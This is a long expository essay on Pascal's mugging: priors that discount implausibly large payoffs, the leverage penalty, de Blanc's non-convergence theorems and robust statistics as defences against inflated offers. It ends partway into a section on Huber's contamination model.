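# Implausibly Large Payoff Claims: How a Decision-Maker Can Resist Manipulation by Inflated Offers

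## The problem: an offer too large to refuse

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger with no weapon and no credentials asks for a small sum, and promises an enormous reward for paying or threatens enormous harm for refusing. The decision-maker is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But she weighs outcomes by their probability, and the stranger can always name a figure large enough to make up for her doubt, so she pays. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, also called *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

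Paying looks absurd. The difficulty is to find the faulty step, because each step in the decision-maker's reasoning serves her well in ordinary life.

### The arithmetic of a small bet

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, introduce the standard rule of rational choice with a coin toss. Heads brings the decision-maker $10, tails costs her $1, and she may decline the bet. The probability of an outcome is her degree of confidence that it will happen, and its utility is a number for how much she values it. Decision theorists today typically treat utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the preferences need not be selfish. An act's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. If she values every dollar equally, taking the bet has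 an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining has an expected utility of 0. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she takes the bet.

Suppose that the coin belongs to the person offering the bet and might have tails on both sides. Before any toss, she puts the odds of that at 1 to 1,000. This is her prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence. She then watches ten trial tosses land tails. This always happens with a two-tailed coin, but a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing it. The evidence is therefore 1,024 times as probable if the coin is two-tailed as it is if the coin is fair, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her prior odds by it gives new odds slightly better than even that the coin is two-tailed. The bet is still worth about 1.7 to her. After thirteen tails in a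 row, its value is negative and she should decline it.

The evidence changed her mind about the coin, while the stakes stayed at ten dollars and one dollar. Pascal's mugger offers almost no evidence and instead raises the stakes.

### The dialogue in the alley

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to pay Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the contents. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. By Pascal's estimate, the expected return is now twice what he would hand over.

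Pascal has a good answer to this. The wallet holds 10 livres, and his 1 in 1,000 was the chance of getting 100 livres. He thinks he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres, and he doubts that the man has that much money. His probability falls as the promised sum rises, so the mugging fails.

The mugger then makes his offer in utility instead of money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and counts utility in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and adds that his utility function has no upper limit, that two happy days are twice as good as one, and that he accepts neither risk aversion nor any discount for delay. The mugger now claims magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) to the mugger having these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to him both having them and using them to keep any promise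 he might make.

Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day, or 1 "Util". A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal, because 10¹⁶ days times a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is 1 Util. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 Utils, a surplus of 99 over what Pascal gives up. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

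Pascal's mistake is to commit himself to one probability for every promise, however extravagant, before the mugger names the figure. He had not made that mistake with the 20,000 livres. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* cites the philosopher Peter Baumann, who called a probability that ignores the size of the payoff "extremely implausible". The essay also points out that if the probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can keep raising his offer until Pascal accepts. Pascal's defense therefore depends on whether some principled prior falls fast enough.

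### Why a complexity penalty does not help

Yudkowsky's original version is a threat. A stranger demands five dollars, or else he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall, with a 3 in each layer. The stranger's number has four arrows. Yudkowsky was asking what prior to give an AI that would act on such a calculation whatever the result, but the puzzle is the same for any decision-maker.

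He started from the best-known formal version of Occam's razor, a complexity penalty in which the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis. In the version due to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of inductive inference, the description is a computer program, measured by its length in bits. A 20-bit hypothesis has its prior reduced by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Evidence can quickly offset a penalty of this size. Yudkowsky (2013), in the follow-up post *Pascal's Muggle*, gives the example of tossing a coin twenty times and writing down the result. The observer ends up believing in a sequence whose prior was about one in a million.

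The penalty does work against some muggers. Magic powers can be described briefly in English, but the full hypothesis is long because it has to include the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind that leads its inhabitant to make this offer. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A hypothesis of 332 bits already has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the mugger's story plausibly takes more bits than that, so the offer is worth next to nothing.

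Then he promises a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For a low prior to offset that payoff, his story would have to take on the order of a googol bits to describe, and the observable universe holds only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But "ten to the power of a googol" is seven words long, and the program that computes it is also short. Going from a googol to a googolplex adds only a small number of bits to the hypothesis. If it adds 20, the prior drops by a factor of a million, while the payoff grows by a factor with about a googol digits. The number 3^^^3 is far larger still, and it too has a short program.

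By this calculation, Bostrom's figures are too small to make Yudkowsky's point. A thousand quadrillion is 10¹⁸, and a complexity penalty of about 60 bits cancels it. Yudkowsky says he would happily give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, and that a promise needs at least two exponentiations to outweigh the penalty. He is right about the penalty, but Bostrom's dialogue does not depend on it, because Pascal names his own credence and the mugger would have promised more if Pascal had named a smaller one.

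Yudkowsky also considered assigning lower prior probability to hypotheses whose programs need more running time and memory. This would stop the mugger, since simulating 3^^^^3 people takes a great deal of both. He called it "a hack" and doubted that it was true. Such a prior favours universes that take less computation to simulate, so a decision-maker who adopted it might have to conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

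### Sums that never settle

A decision-maker with unbounded utility can face this problem even if no stranger makes her an offer. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) proves that, under priors of this kind, her expected utilities are undefined, so she cannot use them to compare her options.

In his model the world is an unknown function. The decision-maker feeds it a whole number, her action, and gets a whole number back, the result. She has tried finitely many actions and remembers what each one returned. The theorem needs these assumptions:

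- She gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits what she has seen.
- Those probabilities do not shrink too fast: some positive computable function of a hypothesis's place in the list of programs always stays at or below them. A prior that halves with each step down the list passes this test.
- Her utility has no limit in size, and some unbounded computable function stays at or below its absolute value.

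The expected utility of any action she has not yet tried is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of probability times utility. De Blanc shows that this sum does not converge.

The proof depends on how fast the outputs of short programs can grow. With all the programs listed in order, B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the untried action. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers in computability theory, and no computable function stays above it. If some computable function F did, one could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), because it is the largest output of the first p programs, and this contradicts the assumption that F stays above B.

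Because the prior's probabilities have a computable floor, the reciprocal of that floor is also computable, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the decision-maker has observed and gives the new action a utility, positive or negative, of size at least B. The hypothesis's probability times its utility is therefore at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. For computable utility functions, the expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

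Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to a decision-maker who acts and observes over an endless series of rounds. If her utility is unbounded above, in a way that a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If her utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Learning from experience does not solve the problem, because the environments that cause it fit her observations so far perfectly, and updating on those observations can only raise their probabilities or leave them unchanged.

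De Blanc considers one assumption of this second theorem questionable, namely that utility depends only on the decision-maker's perceptions. This is like a person caring about how her family appears to her and not about her family. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies automatically. He says the result could also be avoided with a narrower set of hypotheses or a utility function that no program can compute. His example of such a function sets utility equal to the complexity of the stream of perceptions. It is unbounded and still has finite expectations, but it is hard to imagine anyone valuing that complexity. He says the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

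An agent with a well-defined utility function may still have no best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which works in a similar setting, describes a case where the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is optimal. The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

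### Exploitation, and domination by remote possibilities

The mugging combines two problems that can occur separately. One is exploitation. Pascal loses his wallet because the mugger hears his credence and then chooses the size of the payoff. As *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes, the mugger can repeat the offer until Pascal is broke. The mugger could also ask for help spreading a cult or bombing a building instead of money. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where Pascal tells his friend Arnauld what happened and they consider how far he could protect himself from future muggers by allowing for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

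The other problem remains even without a claimant. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes a decision-maker whose every choice depends on tiny probabilities of affecting 3↑↑4 people, until even smaller probabilities of affecting 3↑↑5 people outweigh those. Such probabilities can determine even an ordinary choice, such as whether to take the bus.

Unless the probabilities of such possibilities cancel exactly, any tiny difference is multiplied by 3^^^^3 and decides the matter, a difficulty already present in Yudkowsky's text. A reader commenting under the 2007 post argued that they do cancel. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all anyone knows, cause vast suffering in some world outside ours, but it might just as easily prevent it, so it gives no reason to type or to refrain. De Blanc's theorem makes cancellation harder still to rely on, since infinitely many terms of size 1 or more do not add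 up to a definite number in any order. The symmetry is also doubtful once a claimant speaks because, as another commenter put it, people keep their word more often than chance would dictate.

Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. A flat rule against paying strangers protects a decision-maker from the claimant, but her expected utility for taking the bus is still undefined. If she adopts a bounded utility function, her sums converge, but a claimant can still sometimes exploit her. In an example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, utility is capped at 20 billion units and paying the claimant loses her 20. She will pay if she thinks he has a better than one-in-a-billion chance of delivering the maximum.

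*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a case in which the two problems overlap. The mugger is a man in a pub who wants a pint. He argues, without claiming any magical powers, that an everyday act has some minute chance of affecting the entire human future. He cites research on how long and large that future could be, and on existential risk (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). Calling him a liar does not help much, because the possibility he points to existed before he spoke.

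### What separates the mugging from Pascal's Wager

The name comes from Pascal's argument for believing in God, though the resemblance can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out that argument in three premises: wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, while every other outcome has finite utility; the probability that God exists is positive; and one should maximise expected utility. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so wagering for God is the better choice however small that probability is.

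Several of the best-known objections target the infinite payoff. Hájek and Jackson explain that a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, as does one who wagers only if a ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. The premises therefore fail to single out wagering. Infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom of standard decision theory. Someone who prefers salvation to $1, and $1 to nothing, should find some gamble between salvation and nothing exactly as good as $1. If salvation has infinite value, no such gamble exists. There are also many possible gods, each offering an infinite reward for different conduct. Since those infinities are all the same size, as Yudkowsky notes, it is easy to argue that they cancel.

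None of this helps against the mugger. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal raises his doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay him is therefore worth half as much as paying, as it should be, and continuity holds. Hájek and Jackson show that the Wager can also work with a finite reward, using the mugger's method. Its audience is finite, so some member gives God's existence the smallest positive probability, and a large enough finite reward will persuade that person and everyone else.

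### Where a defence can sit

Pascal could have resisted at several points, the earliest being his prior. He could have made his probability fall at least as fast as the promised payoff grew, as he seemed ready to do when the offer was in livres. This is called a payoff-discounting prior. One example is the economist Robin Hanson's leverage penalty, which puts the chance of being in a position to decide the fate of N people at around 1/N. Such a prior can make the expected-utility sums converge for an unbounded computable utility function only if it lacks the computable floor that de Blanc's proof requires.

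He could also have questioned how he was reading the claim. The mugger's words are evidence, and they come from a man who wants a wallet and chose the figure after hearing the odds. How much weight such a claim deserves depends on who would make it and why.

Pascal could also have rejected the utility function he had agreed to, in which 1,000 quadrillion happy days are a hundred times as good as 10 quadrillion. Or he could have kept his probabilities and utilities and changed his decision rule to ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. If he rejects all of these options, he must pay, as he did in the alley, and accept the view that philosophers call fanaticism: for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better.

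## Giving large payoffs a small prior probability

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal lowers his probability that the mugger will keep his promise when the mugger offers 20,000 livres, but stops lowering it once the mugger offers happy days of life instead. Baumann (2009) argues in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to the dialogue, that Pascal should have kept lowering it, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to keep his promise. Baumann points out in a footnote that the mugger did not object when Pascal reasoned this way about the livres.

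In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite the dialogue so that Pascal refuses to name any odds until he has heard the reward. He compares the mugger's trick to a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins, so whoever speaks second can always win.

Making the mugger speak first only helps if Pascal's probability keeps falling as the promise grows, and it is not obvious why it should. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an online essay, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to supply any amount. A man who can conjure up 10 quadrillion happy days can presumably conjure up 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's doubt is about the magic and does not depend on the number. Baumann's reply therefore needs a reason for the probability to keep falling even if the magic is real.

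### The leverage penalty

In response to Yudkowsky's original threat, Robin Hanson suggested in 2007 assuming that what a random person claims to be able to do has little correlation with whether huge numbers of people get hurt. *Pascal's Muggle* turns this into a counting argument.

A person is pivotal for N people if her decision settles the fate of all of them. This definition needs limits, because if a result depends on a thousand people's decisions in a row, no single person settled it. Yudkowsky allows at most 10 deciders in the chain leading to any one event. He also allows each person's fate to be largely settled on at most 10 occasions, meaning that those decisions fix how well that person's life goes to within about half.

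If K people in a world of P people are each pivotal for N people, there are KN pairs of a pivotal person and someone whose fate she settles.

- Each of the K pivotal people belongs to N such pairs, so there are K × N pairs.
- Nobody's fate can be settled by more than 10 deciders on each of 10 occasions, so each of the P people is on the receiving end of at most 100 pairs. There are at most 100 × P pairs.
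- Therefore K × N is at most 100 × P, and the pivotal share of the population, K/P, is at most 100/N.

A person chosen at random from this world has at most a 100/N chance of being pivotal for N people, regardless of the world's size. For a googol people, that is at most 1 in 10⁹⁸. The 100 comes from Yudkowsky's arbitrary limits. Other limits would change that number, but the bound would still be inversely proportional to N.

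This answers the objection about magic. Even if the mugger's powers are real and he could save a googolplex people as easily as a googol, the decision-maker still has to be one of the very few people whose five dollars determines whether they are saved. The more people who depend on such a decision, the smaller the share of people who get to make one.

The argument assumes that the population is finite. If there were infinitely many people, numbered from 1, person 1 could decide the fate of the first N people, person 2 that of the next N, and so on. Everyone would then decide the fate of N people, yet nobody's fate would depend on more than one person. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* raises this case and objects that a theory of rationality should not depend on what cosmologists currently believe about the size of the universe. Yudkowsky responds that if the problem arises only with infinity,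 infinity may be the cause, but this doesn't really answer the objection.

The leverage penalty also assumes that a large world has no higher prior probability than an equally simple small one. Some people think a world with more inhabitants deserves a higher prior, because it offers more chances to exist. If the decision-maker raises a world's prior in proportion to its population, the factor of N she adds cancels the penalty's division by N, and she loses the protection. Yudkowsky himself worried that his proposal might have crazy implications for anthropic problems, which concern what an observer can infer from her own existence and position.

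### Three slopes, and an offer made in pennies

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases, based on how fast the probability falls as the promised payoff, N, grows. If it falls more slowly than 1/N, the mugger still wins by raising his offer. If it falls in proportion to 1/N, the expected payoff is the same for every promise. If it falls faster than 1/N, the expected payoff shrinks as the promise grows.

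The essay still prefers a 1/N prior to a steeper one, because a mugger can exploit a steeper prior by splitting up his offer. Instead of asking for $20, he asks for one penny and says that he will ask another 1,999 times, with a correspondingly small reward for each penny. Under a steep prior, small rewards are much more believable than large ones, so a decision-maker who would refuse the $20 offer accepts every penny offer and loses the same $20. The essay claims that anyone with a 1/N prior who refuses the $20 offer also refuses the penny offers.

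To test this, suppose the $20 offer promises $2 million and each penny offer promises $1,000, so the totals match. For simplicity, assume she values every dollar equally, judges each offer separately, and gives a $1,000 promise a 1 in 200 chance of being kept. The table shows what she thinks the offers are worth under four priors.

| How her probability changes as the promise grows | Worth of the $20 offer | Worth of one penny offer | What she does |
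|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $10,000 | $5 | Accepts both |
| Falls with the square root of the promise | About $224 | $5 | Accepts both |
| Falls in proportion to the promise (1/N) | $5 | $5 | Refuses the $20 offer, accepts every penny offer |
| Falls with the square of the promise | A quarter of a cent | $5 | Refuses the $20 offer, accepts every penny offer |

So the essay's claim is wrong for a prior that depends on the size of the payoff. With a 1/N prior, every offer is worth $5, and 2,000 offers are worth 2,000 times as much as one. She refuses to pay $20 for a single large offer but pays $20 in total for the same payoff split into 2,000 smaller offers. The two are worth the same only under the flat prior in the table, which is the prior that made Pascal vulnerable to the mugger.

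The claim is true if her probability depends on the ratio of the reward to the price. That ratio is 100,000 to 1 for both the $20 offer and each penny offer, so she treats them alike. This is probably close to what the essay means, because it says that a decision-maker whose constant is 0.9 will refuse every mugging and one whose constant is 1.1 will accept. But on this reading, splitting the offer makes no difference under *any* slope, since the ratio never changes, so the argument gives no reason to prefer 1/N to something steeper. Hanson's reasoning doesn't support this reading either, because it concerns how many people an act affects, whatever the mugger charges.

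A better defence is to keep a running total, because all 2,000 offers come from one man and the decision-maker doesn't know how much he can deliver altogether. Suppose she thinks he has a 5/x chance of being able to deliver at least $x in total. Her first penny buys a promise of $1,000, which is worth $5 to her, as before. The second penny brings in another $1,000 only if he can deliver $2,000, which is half as likely, so it is worth $2.50. The third is worth $1.67. The 500th is worth exactly a penny, so she stops there. She has then spent $5, which is also the most she would have paid for any single offer.

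The mugger gains nothing by splitting the offer more finely. If he asks for a tenth of a penny at a time, she stops after 5,000 payments and has again spent $5. She must keep a single account for him and all his friends, because otherwise her valuation would reset with each new claimant. A steeper prior reduces her loss. If the probability falls with the square of the total, the second penny offer is worth a quarter as much as the first and the third a ninth as much, and she stops after 22 pennies. Splitting offers is therefore no argument against steep priors. The case for 1/N rests on the counting argument, which sets only an upper limit and so also allows a steeper prior.

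*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that the decision-maker can learn by lowering her constant each time a mugger fails to deliver, which keeps her total losses finite. This works well enough for small promises. But if she gave a promise 1 chance in 400,000, she already expected it to fail, so she learns very little about the next mugger when it does.

### Why the leverage penalty needs a partner

The counting argument shows how rare pivotal people are within a world, but not how probable each world is. The probability that exactly N lives are at stake cannot also be proportional to 1/N for every N. Only one of these hypotheses can be true, so their probabilities must not add up to more than 1, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. It grows slowly (the first billion terms add up to only about 21), but no rescaling will bring the total down to 1.

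A small change fixes the total. Let the probability that exactly N lives are at stake be 1/(N × (N + 1)), which gives 1/2 for one life, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. These probabilities sum to exactly 1 over all N, so this is a valid prior. They fall about as fast as 1/N², and the probability that *at least* N lives are at stake is 1/N. The expected payoff is still infinite, because multiplying each probability by its N gives 1/(N + 1), and adding these up gives the same endless sum as before, without its first term.

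Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits the same weakness. Their Pascal eventually agrees to state his odds in advance, using a formula that gives x days of bliss a probability of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000). One day gets a probability of about one in a billion, and no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. Pascal guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ and calculates that the deal is worth a few billionths of a day.

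The mugger's Boss then appears, and the mugger explains that she has arranged for 2ˣ of his colleagues to silently promise the same whenever he offers x days. The 2ˣ colleagues exactly cancel Pascal's 1/2ˣ, so infinitely many of the larger promises each add close to a millionth of a day to the sum. Pascal thinks the story has a 1 in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but the sum is still infinite after he discounts it by that chance. He can repair the formula by putting 2ˣ in the denominator, but when the mugger asks for a reason to use the new formula, other than wanting to keep his wallet, he cannot give one. Hiller and Hasan conclude that this approach is ad hoc and argue instead that refusing the mugger may be just as likely to bring an enormous reward.

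Yudkowsky's solution is to multiply the two penalties. Suppose a hypothesis takes K bits to describe and, if true, makes N lives depend on the decision-maker. The complexity penalty gives it a weight of 1/2ᴷ, and the leverage penalty divides that by N. To get the expected payoff, she multiplies the result by N, so the Ns cancel and the hypothesis contributes 1/2ᴷ of a life, however large N is. In the standard encoding, no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights 1/2ᴷ add up to at most 1 over all programs. The expected payoff is therefore finite, and with Yudkowsky's limits on who counts as pivotal, it is at most about 100 lives.

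This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem. His proof requires a computable lower bound on the probabilities, and dividing by N removes that bound because some short programs produce values of N that grow faster than any computable function.

The complexity penalty also prevents a comic outcome that Yudkowsky describes, in which the decision-maker haggles with the mugger. He asks for $5 to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and she gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so the expected benefit is one life saved for $5. She finds this reasonable but not outstanding, and asks him to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny instead. He agrees. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so the expected benefit is still one life, and she pays the penny.

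Under a pure 1/N prior, the mugger can't raise the value of his offer by naming a bigger number, but he can still make the offer worth accepting by charging less than that constant value. The complexity penalty makes the constant tiny. If his story takes 100 bits to describe, the offer is worth less than 10⁻³⁰ of a life. Even if she values a life at $10 million, that is less than 10⁻²³ dollars, which is smaller than any amount she could actually pay.

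### Does the prior describe the world or protect the wallet?

A belief should depend on what the world is like. Lowering a probability to avoid an unwelcome conclusion looks like cheating, and philosophers sometimes call this kind of solution dogmatic.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the counting argument, which makes no reference to anyone's money and is true of every finite world, whether or not anyone gets mugged. Yudkowsky takes the worry seriously and asks what reality would have to be like for the combined penalties to be correct as frequencies. His answer uses the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe gets a share of reality that halves with every extra bit of its program, and that share is divided equally among its parts. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts, each part gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of the universe's share. Yudkowsky calls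 what is shared "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name, to remind himself that he does not understand it. The picture suggests that the two penalties are consistent with each other, but it gives no evidence that either is correct.

In one of his dialogues, though, he does argue backwards, inferring that his probability must be around 1/3↑↑↑3 because he is refusing to pay, and because otherwise his expected utilities would not converge. One can defend this by comparing it to Occam's razor. Someone who starts out thinking that every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally likely will still give the last toss a 50% chance of heads after seeing 99 heads. To learn from experience she has to assume in advance that simple patterns are more probable, and experience cannot justify that assumption without circularity. Perhaps a prior that penalises large payoffs is likewise an assumption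 she needs before she can make decisions at all.

The comparison with learning is imperfect. We know of no way to learn without favouring some patterns over others, but a decision-maker can handle huge promises without this prior, for example by using a utility function with an upper limit. The need to decide is therefore not enough reason to choose this prior over the alternatives.

Yudkowsky's mugger challenges his certainty by asking whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but says this is no reason to raise the probability of any particular claim, because raising them all would make the total exceed 1. This reply doesn't justify a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. A complexity penalty alone might give the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and probabilities assigned this way already add up to no more than 1. Only the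 leverage penalty requires the much lower figure, so Yudkowsky's certainty can be no better founded than the counting argument behind that penalty.

There is also some doubt about whether people who refuse the mugger hold such a probability. Suppose that he has just performed an astonishing miracle, and adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 people, then some unrelated and rather surprising claim is true as well. Later, a third party offers a bet on that claim. Most people would look at the odds with new interest. Someone who really gave the mugger's story a chance of 1/3↑↑↑3 would not, since even a miracle could hardly make a dent in that number. (How she should respond to the miracle itself is a separate problem.)

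### One very long life

Yudkowsky's mugger offers to save a vast number of people, while Bostrom's offers a vast number of happy days to Pascal alone. If the leverage penalty counts people, it doesn't lower the probability of Bostrom's offer, because only one person's fate is at stake. The same problem arises with threats to one person. For example, a stranger might say that he will lock the decision-maker in a spaceship and keep her there, alive and uncomfortable, for 3↑↑↑3 years.

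The penalty can be restated to cover these cases. *Pascal's Muggle* gives a version that counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. A point chosen at random is very unlikely to be one of the few that control an enormous number of others. Days of life can be counted in the same way. In a life of N days, only a few can be days on which all the rest depend, so a day chosen at random has a chance of order 1/N of being one of them. For the offer to be genuine, Pascal's day in the alley would have to be one of those few out of 1,000 quadrillion.

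This sounds odd but does no harm in ordinary life. An 18-year-old choosing a career may be deciding how her next 20,000 days will go. Before considering any evidence, she should think it unlikely that today is a day that matters so much. But her age, the date and the application form in front of her are easily enough to convince her that it is.

The same version gives Hiller and Hasan's Pascal the reason he lacked. When the Boss adds 2ˣ colleagues who each promise x days, the number of days that depend on Pascal's decision rises from x to x × 2ˣ. A penalty on the total number of days at stake grows correspondingly, without Pascal changing his rule to fit the case.

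Counting people or days leaves a gap, because Bostrom's mugger says he can grant any finite amount of *utility* and could promise all of it in a single afternoon of unimaginable joy. To resist this offer, the decision-maker would have to assume that twice as much joy requires twice as much of something countable, such as brain activity. That may be true of creatures like us, but the mugger claims to come from somewhere else, where it may not hold.

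### What the people in the street should believe

Suppose that a bystander overhears the mugger's offer. The mugger isn't asking her for money, so she has no leverage, and the leverage penalty seems not to apply to her. If it doesn't, she could reasonably believe that the man he is asking is about to save 3↑↑↑3 people, while that man could not. Two people with the same evidence would then have very different beliefs about the mugger.

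Someone who overhears an offer will usually agree with its recipient about how likely it is to be genuine, because being near a pivotal person is also rare. Imagine a universe of N people in which one person receives a genuine offer and a fraction f of the population receive false ones. Every offer is overheard by k people. Among recipients, there is one genuine case for every f × N false ones. Among those who overhear, there are k genuine cases for every k × f × N false ones, which is the same ratio, so they should be exactly as sceptical as the recipients.

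The same reasoning applies to a lottery. On a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, one woman wins, and an official comes to her door to check her identity card. But on that day, one person in every 3↑↑3 dresses up as a lottery official to steal cards. Such impostors are extremely rare, yet there are 3↑↑↑3/3↑↑3 of them, a number far too large to write out, and only one real official. The woman should keep her card, and her neighbour would be right to tell her so.

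The agreement breaks down if everybody is watching. Suppose the whole universe sees the offer on television, and the spectators wonder whether they live in a universe of N people, where the offer is genuine, or in a much smaller one, where it is a hoax. Nearly everyone is a spectator in either universe, so being a spectator is no evidence for either. But the person on the screen has a far smaller chance of being chosen in the larger universe, so under the leverage penalty she should strongly favour the hoax. The same broadcast then justifies different odds for different people, which looks like one of the strange anthropic results that Yudkowsky was afraid of.

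### Choosing a policy for every copy

The leverage penalty depends on the decision-maker asking how likely she is to be in a certain position, which she might not do. If she follows updateless decision theory, she chooses the policy with the best expected result overall, judged by what she knew before learning her position.

Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of her. A being with power over all of them approaches one copy, disguised as an ordinary man, and asks for $5 without offering any evidence. If that copy refuses, he kills the rest. None of the others ever experiences anything similar. This hypothesis is wildly improbable but not very complicated, so the complexity penalty cannot bring its probability anywhere near 1/3↑↑↑3. The leverage penalty doesn't apply, because she doesn't need to be the copy he approaches. Some copy certainly will be, and the policy of paying saves all the others,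 so by her own standards she should pay.

One response, suggested by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that a universe big enough for one person to control the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people may well contain a comparable number of people who wrongly believe they have such control. A policy of paying applies to them as well, so their losses grow with the size of the universe just as the benefit does.

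Suppose a universe has N people, a fraction f of whom will receive false offers, and let p be the probability that it also contains one genuine offer to save N lives. If everyone who receives an offer pays, the expected number of lives saved is p × N and the number of payments is about f × N. Each payment therefore saves p/f lives on average, regardless of N. If f is one in a million and p is one in a quadrillion, each payment saves a billionth of a life. At $10 million a life, that is worth one cent, so she keeps her $5. She needs to know how often such offers are genuine and how often they are false, and the size of the promise has no bearing on either.

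The reply depends on there being many mistaken people, but the hypothesis about the copies says that there are none. In that case a single payment saves p × N lives, which again depends on N. The counting argument gives her no reason to insist that a universe so free of error is itself fantastically improbable, because it limits how many people can be pivotal but doesn't determine how many must be wrong.

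### Is twice as much always twice as good?

All of these calculations assume that saving 2N people is exactly twice as good as saving N. This assumption makes a probability of 1/N necessary, and Alex Mennen argued in *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (2017) that people's actual preferences don't fit it at all.

Mennen offers a choice that doesn't involve a mugger. In the first option, humanity is certain to grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance of a civilisation of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct immediately. If value is proportional to the number of people, the second option is worth ten times as much as the first. Mennen thinks almost everyone would choose the first option and consider the gamble crazy.

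A defender can say that value is still close to proportional for any difference one person could make, since she affects only a small part of a very large universe. This is reasonable for charities and birds, but it does not help with the mugger, who claims to offer a payoff that is large on any scale.

Mennen thinks that people refuse the mugger because there is a limit to how much they care about any outcome, and that they use the leverage penalty afterwards to explain the refusal. He is too quick to treat the refusal as proof, because someone who refuses might think the probability is low enough, as Hanson does. But his example of a choice between two civilisations is harder to explain that way. A 10% chance is not small, so a decision-maker who turns down the gamble cannot say the larger payoff was too improbable.

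## Limiting what one extreme report can do: robust statistics

The leverage penalty makes a huge payoff improbable before anyone promises one. Robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that may be partly wrong, offers a way to handle the promise once it is made. It treats the claimant's figure as a possibly corrupt data point and limits how far any single data point can move the conclusion.

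Suppose a decision-maker has reports on 100 past offers. Ninety-nine of the offers paid 1, and the last report lists a payoff of 1,000,000. The mean is 1,000,099 divided by 100, or about 10,001. The median, which is the middle value when the reports are sorted by size, is 1. If she goes by the mean, she will pay 10,000 for the next offer. Whoever wrote the last report could have added six more zeros, which would have raised the mean to about ten billion and left the median at 1.

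### A model of partly corrupt data

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Each observation comes from an assumed source P with probability 1 − ε and from some other source Q with probability ε, called the contamination, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The decision-maker has some idea of what P looks like but knows nothing about Q, which could be a recording error, a broken instrument or a liar.

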